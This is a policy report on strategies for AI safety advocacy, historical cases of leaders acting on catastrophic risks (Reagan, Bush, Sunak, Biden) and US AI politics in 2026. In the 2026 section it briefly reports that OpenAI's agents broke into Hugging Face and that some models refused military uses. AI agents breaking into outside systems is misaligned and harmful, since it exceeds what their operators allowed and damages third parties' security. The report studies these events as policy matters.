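AI safety advocates have mostly worked behind the scenes, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Those who want to continue this way argue that a small audience can take in the full argument and its uncertainties, which would be reduced to a slogan for a mass audience. They also think working this way is quicker, and note that officials work on asteroid impacts and biological weapons without any popular demand. The best reply is that those programmes threaten few commercial interests, whereas strict rules on frontier models would be expensive for some of the world's richest firms.

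Insiders may also be less accurate than this argument assumes. Congressional aides badly misjudged public opinion in their own districts, and officials hear about AI mostly from companies. When policy is made with little public attention, errors that all the participants share go uncorrected.

The fear of polarisation is better supported. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states around the start of 2022, about 2% of those they had emailed, and followed debates on AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. AI had no fixed place in party politics then, and sponsors could choose which policy field to put a bill in. They won support from both parties by avoiding fields where the parties were already fighting and by relying on academics whom both sides trusted. Cooperation became harder as AI became attached to subjects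 that one party regards as its own, as lobbying became better organised, and as legislators began to argue over stronger rules.

But none of these changes needed a mass movement, so keeping quiet may not prevent them. Private persuasion can also polarise legislators, as Zelizer's briefings did.

**Mobilising through everyday harms.** Trippenbach and colleagues accept that most people won't mobilise over the risk of extinction. They argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers with no link to their own lives. They would start with harms to jobs and children, and expect the resulting public pressure to produce rules that also reduce the larger risks.

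A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, to find which would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Jobs ranked first and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably explains little of the overall ranking, but wording may explain more. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, and three different messages on extinction might have done better. Picking a message in a survey also takes much less effort than writing to a senator. In the focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Still,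 the Social Change Lab's survey in Britain also ranked extinction last. Trippenbach and colleagues add that online searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news stories in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots.

Leicht objects to the next step in their plan. He argues that once an aspect of AI becomes prominent, policy on it follows what voters are already angry about, such as the economy or large corporations, and no longer reflects the technical merits. Voters who fear for their jobs want help with their jobs, so Congress could tax companies that replace workers with AI and never require a test for loss of control. The finding that speeches about work accounted for most of the growth in parliamentary speeches about AI fits his warning.

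Hoes and Gilardi's evidence that AI's harms don't compete for public concern partly supports the plan. Some rules, such as compulsory incident reports and outside audits, could also help both a parent worried about chatbots and a regulator worried about loss of control. Much therefore depends on who writes the bill once the public has asked for one, as it did in 2006.

Leicht's own advice is similar. He thinks that some subjects, including jobs, will become prominent whatever anyone does, and that advocates should have workable proposals ready before politicians look for them. He would keep quiet about frontier safety and international treaties, where he believes a badly designed rule could do more harm than no rule. Heavy regulation might, for example, lead companies to use their strongest models only inside their own laboratories, where governments would have less control over them. He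 criticises safety advocates for encouraging Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose bill he considers incoherent and almost certain to fail.

He also concedes that public anger works well for stopping things, as it did in the fight over state laws, because opponents need not agree on an alternative. And he regards raising the alarm in public as a rational response if companies refuse every compromise. A company that wants quiet negotiations therefore has to compromise on something.

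Some people who brief officials professionally say the main obstacle is a lack of political will, which more research won't fix. Companies have not adopted all the safety practices that experts already recommend, and governments have not required them to. These advocates mostly mean the will of the few hundred people who make and enforce policy, so they are closer to lobbyists than to a mass movement. They want several independent groups to keep meeting with the same officials, because one half-hour meeting rarely changes a mind. They also doubt that an accident would persuade officials by itself, since an official who has never heard of loss of control over AI may see only a cybersecurity problem.

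The main danger in this approach is that hurried officials will lock in a bad rule. How much that matters depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and much of the argument about tactics is a disagreement about that probability. Someone who puts it near 50% will accept a clumsy law that lowers it a little, while someone who puts it at 1% may prefer to wait for a better law.

Others want to take the whole argument to the public. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* compares even the best policy possible under present political conditions to a spiderweb in the path of a Boeing 747, and calls for enough public pressure to make a pause a serious option. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks such a movement would probably do more harm than good. Violence is one possible harm. Transformer reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged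 threat by an activist, and that the campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* responds to a later attack by suggesting that safety advocates raised the alarm before building a broad coalition, which left frightened and angry people without a political outlet.

Reliance on insiders also raises a question of democratic legitimacy, which Leicht says keeps him up at night. AI policy may affect everyone's work and possibly their survival, yet the people shaping it would be ministers, officials, executives and a few campaigners, most of them unelected. Leicht answers that voters choose representatives to work on such problems and can judge the results afterwards. He asks for a quiet period at least until the next presidential election.

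This answer is reasonable for most laws, because a later legislature can repeal them. It is much weaker if companies might build something irreversible while public attention is low, as many safety advocates fear. Voters also can't judge a record they haven't heard about.

Panels of randomly chosen citizens who study a subject with expert help might answer part of the objection. They could hear the full argument without reducing it to an election slogan. However, Schiff notes that the evidence on whether public participation influences policy is mixed. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. But parliament had set up the assembly, and the recommendation reached voters only because the government chose to hold the referendum.

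## Leaders who acted on catastrophic risks and what outlasted them

A head of government can act on a danger that few voters have raised. Ronald Reagan ordered protection for government computers in 1984, George W. Bush planned for a flu pandemic in 2005, and Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden acted on advanced AI in 2023. People credit a film or a book with catching the interest of three of these leaders. Such stories spread because they are fun to tell, so each needs checking against official records and the memories of people who were there.

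### Reagan and computer security

*WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into the computers of the North American air defence command and nearly starts a nuclear war, opened on 3 June 1983. Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) describes what followed, using interviews with participants and papers from the Reagan Library. The next Wednesday, at a White House meeting on arms control, Reagan told 16 members of Congress the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and said that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies led to a directive on computer security.

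Other accounts support the first half of this story. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, describes it in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991) also describes Reagan putting aside his cue cards to tell congressmen the plot, but places the meeting two days after the film and doesn't mention a question to Vessey.

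The link from Reagan's question to the directive is less certain. According to a CIA routing sheet of September 1983, filed with an early draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an aide at the National Security Council had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the film. The sheet mentions neither the film nor Reagan's question, but it does note that the draft now covered computers as well as telecommunications, a significant change in scope. Reagan's question may have prompted that addition. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which prepared the first draft, stood to gain a larger role from it and could have proposed it anyway.

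Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had been worrying about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could get into a shared network. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer, knew that the NSA was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. Ware had also advised the film's writers, so his warning reached a president through the film, sixteen years after he gave it.

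There is little sign that voters wanted a computer security policy. Only about 8% of American households owned a computer in 1984. But *WarGames* was a hit, and the summer it came out, the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of real systems. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members of Congress showed clips from the film at hearings on the first federal anti-hacking laws. A House subcommittee had made its own recommendations on computer security, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found the directive broadly in line with them. Congress might well have acted on computer security in the 1980s even if Reagan had not seen the film.

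Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) on 17 September. The directive set up a steering group of senior cabinet members and, below it, a working committee from more than a dozen departments and agencies. The NSA supplied the committee's permanent secretariat, and the agency's director could set minimum standards for government systems. The published text includes no sum of money. For private systems, the government was only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist their owners, so Kaplan overstates the directive's reach in writing that it put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including business and personal ones.

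Even so, the NSA's new role alarmed Congress, particularly after the steering group issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which covered much ordinary government data. Jack Brooks, a Democratic representative from Texas and a defender of civil liberties, sponsored the Computer Security Act of 1987 to override the directive. The act gave the National Bureau of Standards the job of setting standards for civilian agencies' unclassified systems. The bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American centre for testing AI models.

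The committee lasted much longer than the directive. The National Security Agency's *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87* (1987) gives its postal address, although MEL Magazine says that privacy concerns prevented it from ever forming. President George H. W. Bush replaced the directive in July 1990 and, according to Hansche, set up a committee with a slightly different name to do much the same work. A presidential memorandum re-established its successor in 2026, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

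### Bush and pandemic influenza

Fran Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, recalls in Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* that the president called her into the Oval Office after his summer holiday. She says he handed her John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, a history of the 1918 pandemic, and told her that the country needed a national strategy.

TIME's *Bush v. Bird Flu*, written when Bush announced the plan, confirms that he read the book. His staff said that he had started it in July and finished it at his ranch, and he recommended it at a press conference. (Good Morning America describes his copy as an advance copy of a new book, which can't be quite right, since the hardback had come out in early 2004. He may have had a proof of the paperback.)

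The evidence that the book caused the plan is mainly Townsend's memory. The health department had already published a draft pandemic plan in August 2004, and H5N1, a dangerous strain of bird flu, was spreading across Asia and had recently reached Europe. Bush would have heard about pandemics in 2005 without Barry's book, though perhaps not in as much detail.

Unpreparedness was a leading concern of voters, though flu was not. Hurricane Katrina had struck New Orleans that August, and the public blamed the administration for its slow response. TIME observed that the flu plan suited a president trying to recover politically. Healy and Malhotra found that voters do not usually reward spending on disaster prevention. But a president whom voters have just punished for a failed response has more reason to hope they will.

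On 1 November 2005 Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in emergency funding, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005). TIME itemised the request.

| Purpose | Request, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Faster vaccine production using cell cultures | 2,800 |
| Buying flu vaccines | 1,519 |
| Stockpiling antiviral drugs | 1,029 |
| Developing new treatments and vaccines | 800 |
| Preparing all levels of government | 644 |
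| Detecting and containing outbreaks abroad | 251 |

Congress appropriated $3.8 billion that December and another $2.3 billion in June 2006, about 86% of what Bush had requested. The Senate had already approved a record sum for flu in September, before Bush announced anything, and the House Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, complained that his strategy was "several years too late". A president meets little resistance in Congress when his opponents accuse him of doing too little, but Congress would probably have provided some of the money without him.

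Much of what lasted was written into law. At Bush's request, the December spending law shielded makers of pandemic vaccines and drugs from most lawsuits. A second law, in December 2006, created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal office that pays companies to develop medicines for emergencies. The law's main sponsor, Senator Richard Burr, had introduced an early version two weeks before Bush's speech, so Bush deserves only part of the credit. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, BARDA paid for much of the vaccine development, and the legal shield covered the manufacturers.

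The supplies did not last as well. The government distributed most of the national stockpile's high-grade masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Restocking would have required new money each time, and by then neither Congress nor the White House was thinking much about flu.

### Sunak, the summit and the institute

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that favoured light regulation and treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats". The three company heads signed a public warning about extinction the following week. On 7 June, ten weeks after the white paper, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The usual account of how he came to care about AI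 doesn't include a book or film.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. The dates fit that reading, but they do not show why Sunak acted, and no participant's account as detailed as Townsend's settles the question. Sunak also openly wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and a summit would raise the standing of a country that had recently left the European Union. The claim that three chief executives changed a prime minister's mind in one meeting should therefore count as an inference from the order of events.

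In 2023 British voters were mostly worried about the cost of living, the health service and immigration, and AI came nowhere near the top of polls on the country's most important issues. Sunak was far behind in the polls and had to call an election within little more than a year when he spent the second day of the November summit at Bletchley Park discussing frontier models. It seems unlikely that he did so to win votes.

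The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also turned a temporary taskforce, which had started with £100 million, into the AI Safety Institute. He did not propose a law. The week before the summit, he said Britain would not rush to regulate. Companies that let the institute test their models did so voluntarily.

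Sunak lost office in July 2024, two months after a second summit in Seoul. The series he started continued in Paris and New Delhi, but its subject drifted from safety. Only the Bletchley meeting had "safety" in its title, and the French and Indian hosts gave more time to investment and development. The international scientific report on AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley still appears.

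The institute did better, since Labour kept it and continued to fund it as the AI Security Institute. Three years after a Conservative prime minister founded it with little public demand, it was helping to direct a Labour prime minister's attention, when Andy Burnham read out its warning letter to the Liaison Committee in November 2026.

### Biden's executive order

Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David. Reed said the film, whose villain is an AI that nobody controls, gave Biden more to worry about.

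The chronology makes the film an implausible cause of the executive order. Biden had dropped in on a White House meeting with AI chief executives in May 2023 and met researchers in San Francisco in June. The film opened on 12 July, and by 21 July the White House was saying that it was preparing the order. Reed suggested only that the film added to an existing worry.

More people were uneasy about AI in the United States than were demanding a summit in Sunak's Britain, although unease is weaker than a demand for action. In August 2023, Pew found that 52% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38% the year before. Few of them ranked it above the economy, and no large organisation existed to turn their concern into votes or letters.

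Biden signed the AI executive order on 30 October 2023. Its main provision on catastrophic risk used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report it to the government and share their safety test results. The order also gave other agencies a long list of tasks, from writing testing guidance to appointing chief AI officers. Two days after the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute. Congress passed no law to support the order, but a spending act of March 2024 allowed up to $10 million for the institute.

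The order lasted less than fifteen months. The Republican platform for the 2024 election promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring the companies to report regularly but had not finished it, so the duty to report ended with the order.

Several parts of Biden's AI policy survived. Trump's budget office kept the chief AI officers, and guidance that the standards institute had already published stayed available. The safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with a mission closer to the new administration's interests. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model using the same figure of 10²⁶ operations that Biden's officials had used.

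### The leaders who did nothing

People tell the stories of these four leaders because all four acted. A president who reads an alarming book, worries for a week and moves on leaves almost no record for historians.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Reagan spent 183 weekends at Camp David and usually watched two films on each, or roughly 366 in all. *WarGames* is the only one linked to a directive, though people sometimes connect one or two others with his policies. Weinberg, who attended most of the screenings, says that Reagan watched films for entertainment and rejects the idea that they shaped his policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. A campaigner who heard only about *WarGames* might overestimate a film's chance of influencing a president.

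The known cases could greatly overstate how often worried leaders act. In an invented example, forty leaders become seriously worried about some catastrophe, and ten of them act. Historians notice nine of the ten who act, but only three of the thirty who don't. The record then contains twelve worried leaders, nine of whom acted, so attention seems to lead to action 75% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

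The stories are also retold by people with a reason to embellish them, and fewer people can contradict a story when the cause it gives is more personal. Aides like to describe a president who saw danger coming, and screenwriters like to hear that they changed history.

Researchers could reduce the problem by starting from presidents' questions rather than their decisions. Presidential libraries hold many notes in which a president asks staff to look into something. Researchers could take a random sample of those notes and trace what happened over the next five years, which would show how often a question like Reagan's leads to action. Nobody seems to have done this for catastrophic risks. Recent records would be the most useful for AI, but they won't be public for years.

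### What leaders' deaths reveal

Countries often change leaders because of how things are going, so a change in policy or growth after a new leader arrives may have caused the handover or shared a cause with it. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Jones and Olken addressed this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths should be unrelated to the economy.

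They compiled a list of 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since an assassination may be a response to conditions in the country. After dropping cases with too little data or with two deaths close together, they had 57 deaths left. They compared average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after each death, leaving out the year of the death.

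Growth changes from one five-year period to the next anyway, so they had to test whether it changed more than usual around a death. Their main statistic is:

J = average of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ² ÷ T)

Here σ measures how much growth normally varies from year to year in that country, and T is the number of years in each period, in this case five. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. It was 1.312, meaning that the squared changes were 31% larger than normal variation would produce. Assuming that one leader's quality says nothing about the next one's, the size of the effect follows from J:

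effect = σ × √((J − 1) ÷ T) = 6.0 × √(0.312 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

A leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a large effect. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards, but the average change across all 57 leaders' deaths was close to zero, because some countries lost a good leader and others a bad one. When Jones and Olken repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused the changes in growth.

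Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies, where the same calculation gives 2.1 percentage points. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest where no political parties existed to restrain the leader. There was no detectable effect in democracies. This gives some support to the idea that veto players matter, since a democratic leader has to get past many of them.

Democratic leaders may still matter despite this result. Only about 22 of the deaths were in democracies, too few to reveal a modest effect. The method also detects a leader's influence only if the successor is different, and a democratic leader who dies is usually replaced by a deputy or colleague from the same party.

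The study is even less informative about attention. It measures the combined effect of everything a leader does, from appointing ministers to starting wars, and can't isolate the effect of an afternoon spent on one subject. Growth also misses many policy changes. A president could double the money for pandemic vaccines without visibly changing national income, and Jones and Olken note that leaders may well influence particular policies without affecting growth. Among the policies they checked, they found clear effects on inflation under autocrats but only ambiguous effects on taxes, spending and trade. Finally, a plan for a rare disaster may make no measurable difference for decades, so a five-year comparison would miss most of its value. Reagan, Bush, Sunak and Biden each plainly changed something, even though they all led democracies, where the study found no effect on growth.

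### Why some decisions lasted

The four decisions had different kinds of support to fall back on once the leader's interest faded.

| Decision | Statute | Money | Permanent staff | Both main parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan's directive | None in support, and one against it | No sum named | NSA secretariat | Agreed on the problem, not on the NSA's role |
| Bush's flu plan | Two, in 2005 and 2006 | $6.1 billion, mostly one-off | BARDA, from 2006 | Yes |
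| Sunak's institute | None | £100 million at first, then renewed | Yes | Yes |
| Biden's order | None in support | Up to $10 million for the institute | Only in the institute and agencies | No |

A statute is hard to repeal because a repeal bill has to pass the same legislative gates as the original. Abolishing BARDA would require such a bill, while a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. The gates that make a new AI law so unlikely would also make it hard to repeal.

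A yearly appropriation ends unless someone renews it, so a programme that depends on one needs a little attention every year. Bush's emergency funding bought drugs and masks that later expired. A line in a department's regular budget is safer than a large emergency grant, because officials tend to start next year's budget from this year's. £100 million, a small fraction of what Bush obtained, was enough to found an institute that is still working.

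Every part of these decisions that survived had staff, and I suspect staff matter most when there is no statute. They have a reason to defend their office and can offer a new leader something useful in the first week. They can also adapt. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, the American one dropped "safety", and Reagan's committee has changed its name at least twice. But an office can survive by giving up the work it was founded to do, so its survival proves little unless someone checks which dangers its staff still study.

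When both parties support a decision, a successor has little reason to undo it. Labour did not oppose testing frontier models, and Democrats had wanted more spending on flu. By contrast, the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order. Four cases are too few to show how much each kind of support contributes, and the better-supported decisions may have lasted simply because they were less controversial.

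Public support most clearly helped Bush, whose request reached Congress while voters were still angry about Katrina. It did little for Reagan's directive, although the popularity of *WarGames* apparently helped the anti-hacking laws. Sunak's institute did not need public support. Under Biden, the public was worried but not organised, and revoking his order did no one obvious political harm.

In the two AI cases, the bodies that advise governments and test models have outlasted the terms of the leaders who set them up. Sunak placed no legal duty on AI companies, and the one Biden imposed did not last because it depended on an executive order that his successor could revoke in a day. The 10²⁶ threshold now has legal force in California, where majorities in both chambers of the legislature voted for it.

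## How the United States responded to AI risk in 2026

The United States entered 2026 with no federal law on catastrophic AI risk, and Trump had revoked the executive order Biden had used instead. The year is useful for comparing the effects of elite and mass attention because the two rose at different times. A few senior officials became alarmed in April, while alarm spread through Congress and the news mainly in September. But the officials were worried about cyberattacks on banks, and the September argument was about human extinction, so a difference in results could come from the subject as much as from who was paying attention.

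### Mythos and the spring

In early April Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to only about 40 technology companies. On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them about such models, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026), which cites two unnamed sources. Most of the bank heads were already in Washington for other meetings, which made this one easier to arrange, but Bessent and Powell still made time for it in the week of the launch.

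Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that Bessent became engaged with AI risk after warnings about the systems banks use to send money. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve already had responsibility for those systems, but no department had the same kind of responsibility for an AI model escaping human control.

Ordinary legislators had also heard about Mythos, but their attention was spread across many issues. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about models refusing to let the military kill. Eli Crane, Republican of Arizona, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", and Eric Burlison, Republican of Missouri, asked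 how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

In May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to members of the House Homeland Security Committee, and the committee's cybersecurity panel held a hearing in June. House Republicans later introduced four bills on AI and cyberattacks, which ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* summarises. One would create a board that could investigate major cyber incidents but not regulate anyone. The May demonstration of software flaws may well have led to these bills, which address the same problem, but none of them deals with loss of control.

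Most voters were thinking about other issues. In July, Pew asked an open-ended question about the election, and AI was not among the leading answers. The spring therefore came about as close as any part of 2026 to elite attention to AI risk without mass attention.

### From clearance to a voluntary review

In early May the administration was considering a rule that would require developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, according to The National Law Review. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was signing voluntary testing agreements with developers.

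The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than Hassett's comparison had suggested. It followed months of reported debate inside the administration, which A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* briefly describes. Trump had already withdrawn one version, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes this to concerns that the order could make the United States less competitive in AI.

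According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury 60 days to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency on a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and on a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' early access to such a model. Developers did not have to take part, and the order rules out using the framework for compulsory licensing or clearance (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

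Putting the Treasury in charge of testing AI models is an odd choice that probably reflects Bessent's interest. The deadline, which Latham & Watkins (2026) gives as 1 August, seems to have worked, since the government introduced its voluntary review early that month. But six weeks later the details were still unclear, and industry observers doubted that the review would have much force, according to The Straits Times.

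*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off a crackdown by the administration on Anthropic. If so, one caller with the right access influenced the government more in a week than the House roundtable had in two months. The account deserves some of the same suspicion as the tale of Reagan and *WarGames*, because a single call makes a better story than a long argument between officials.

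The events of spring 2026 show that a few worried officials can get a government to act within months, with little pressure from voters, but that a more senior person can greatly limit the result. Bessent was engaged and Hassett was at least open to compulsory checks, but Trump's order left every developer free to decline checks.

### The September alarm

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and published the warning about human extinction described earlier. He gave up his Anthropic equity to do so. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several people still at the company, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

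Congress already had a reason to listen, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By 11 September dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* lists what some of them proposed on 9 September alone:

- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft.
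- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted urgent talks with China on safeguards and testing.
- Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI that a subcommittee he heads was investigating the Hugging Face attack.

Only Hawley could start on his idea without anyone else's agreement, because he already controlled a subcommittee.

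Senator Bernie Sanders invited all senators to a private briefing on 16 September. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher and critic of the field's direction; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted beforehand that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. British ministers' meetings on AI had roughly the opposite balance. An hour with three experts who were all worried about AI was probably better suited to strengthening existing concern than to persuading sceptics.

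Speaker Mike Johnson had the power to reject Luna's call for a special session and the request in the letter from 107 House Democrats, and he rejected both. On 13 September he told CNN that regulating AI in an emergency session would lose the race with China. Two days later he said that the companies could "self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He wanted a meeting with AI executives instead.

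The Senate looked more promising because Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee that would consider it, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Klobuchar said the bill would require developers to work with government experts to test their models for catastrophic risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control themselves. He would seek unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the weeks after it.

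*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar had both said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

### The accord and Jay Clayton

Later that day Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies. *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had met Trump alone the day before. After the lunch, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, though Trump called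 it morally binding.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Trump had promised this force in September as the "AI Force", and appointing someone to lead it would raise his score for staff from 1 to 2 on the sheet used earlier in this report. Clayton's seniority should help him get the president's attention, but he also has an intelligence service to oversee. His appointment doesn't require companies to do anything.

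### After the election

After the Democrats' victories on 3 November, new people will hold most of the positions that decide whether a bill advances. Committee chairs do not take office until 3 January, but The Rio Times expects Maria Cantwell to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee (*US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). She has called for strong federal standards with independent testing, and was not part of the September talks.

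Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked the Democratic leaders in both houses to keep allies of the technology industry from chairing the committees that matter for AI. According to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, they wanted chairs who would reject voluntary pledges and refuse money from industry political action committees. The groups were trying to use the election result to influence who would oversee AI legislation, a more specific request than asking Congress to take AI seriously.

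Some Democrats want a select committee that would handle AI policy in one place. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had raised the idea with Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, before Coxon's warning, and in September Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

The Senate has the same dispute. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen, to create a select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses, but Ron Wyden wanted to see the details and Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea. Wyden and Sanders both expect to chair committees in January. Sanders organised the September briefing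 and wants to ban superintelligence, so his response suggests that even a very worried senator may hesitate to give up control of the subject. Cruz, who would also lose jurisdiction, said the plan "makes no sense".

There are reasonable arguments for and against a select committee. One Democrat who led their party on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that they thought Coxon was wrong and did not want to use staff time learning about AI, but liked the idea of a select committee that could "do that work for me". This reasoning is close to Herbert Simon's test of whether a new unit absorbs more information than it produces. However, many select committees can investigate but can't send bills to the floor. If this one were set up that way, the existing chairs would keep their power over legislation and have another committee to argue with.

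Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. Lau and colleagues report that he has not taken a position on the committee and that Jeffries declined in October to rule one out. The question was still open in early December.

On 19 November, three representatives launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) describes it as the first in Congress devoted to AI. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The formula used earlier for speeches gives the caucus an effective number of parties of about 1.65, compared with 1 for the September letter.

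The caucus plans to promote bills and, after an AI incident, to bring together developers, officials and independent experts to brief members. It can't schedule a hearing or a vote, but it could still be useful if it keeps two dozen members informed between incidents, when most of their colleagues will have turned to other issues.

### The chip provisions

Limits on chip exports got much further than any bill on frontier safety. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three measures to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would limit sales of chipmaking machines.

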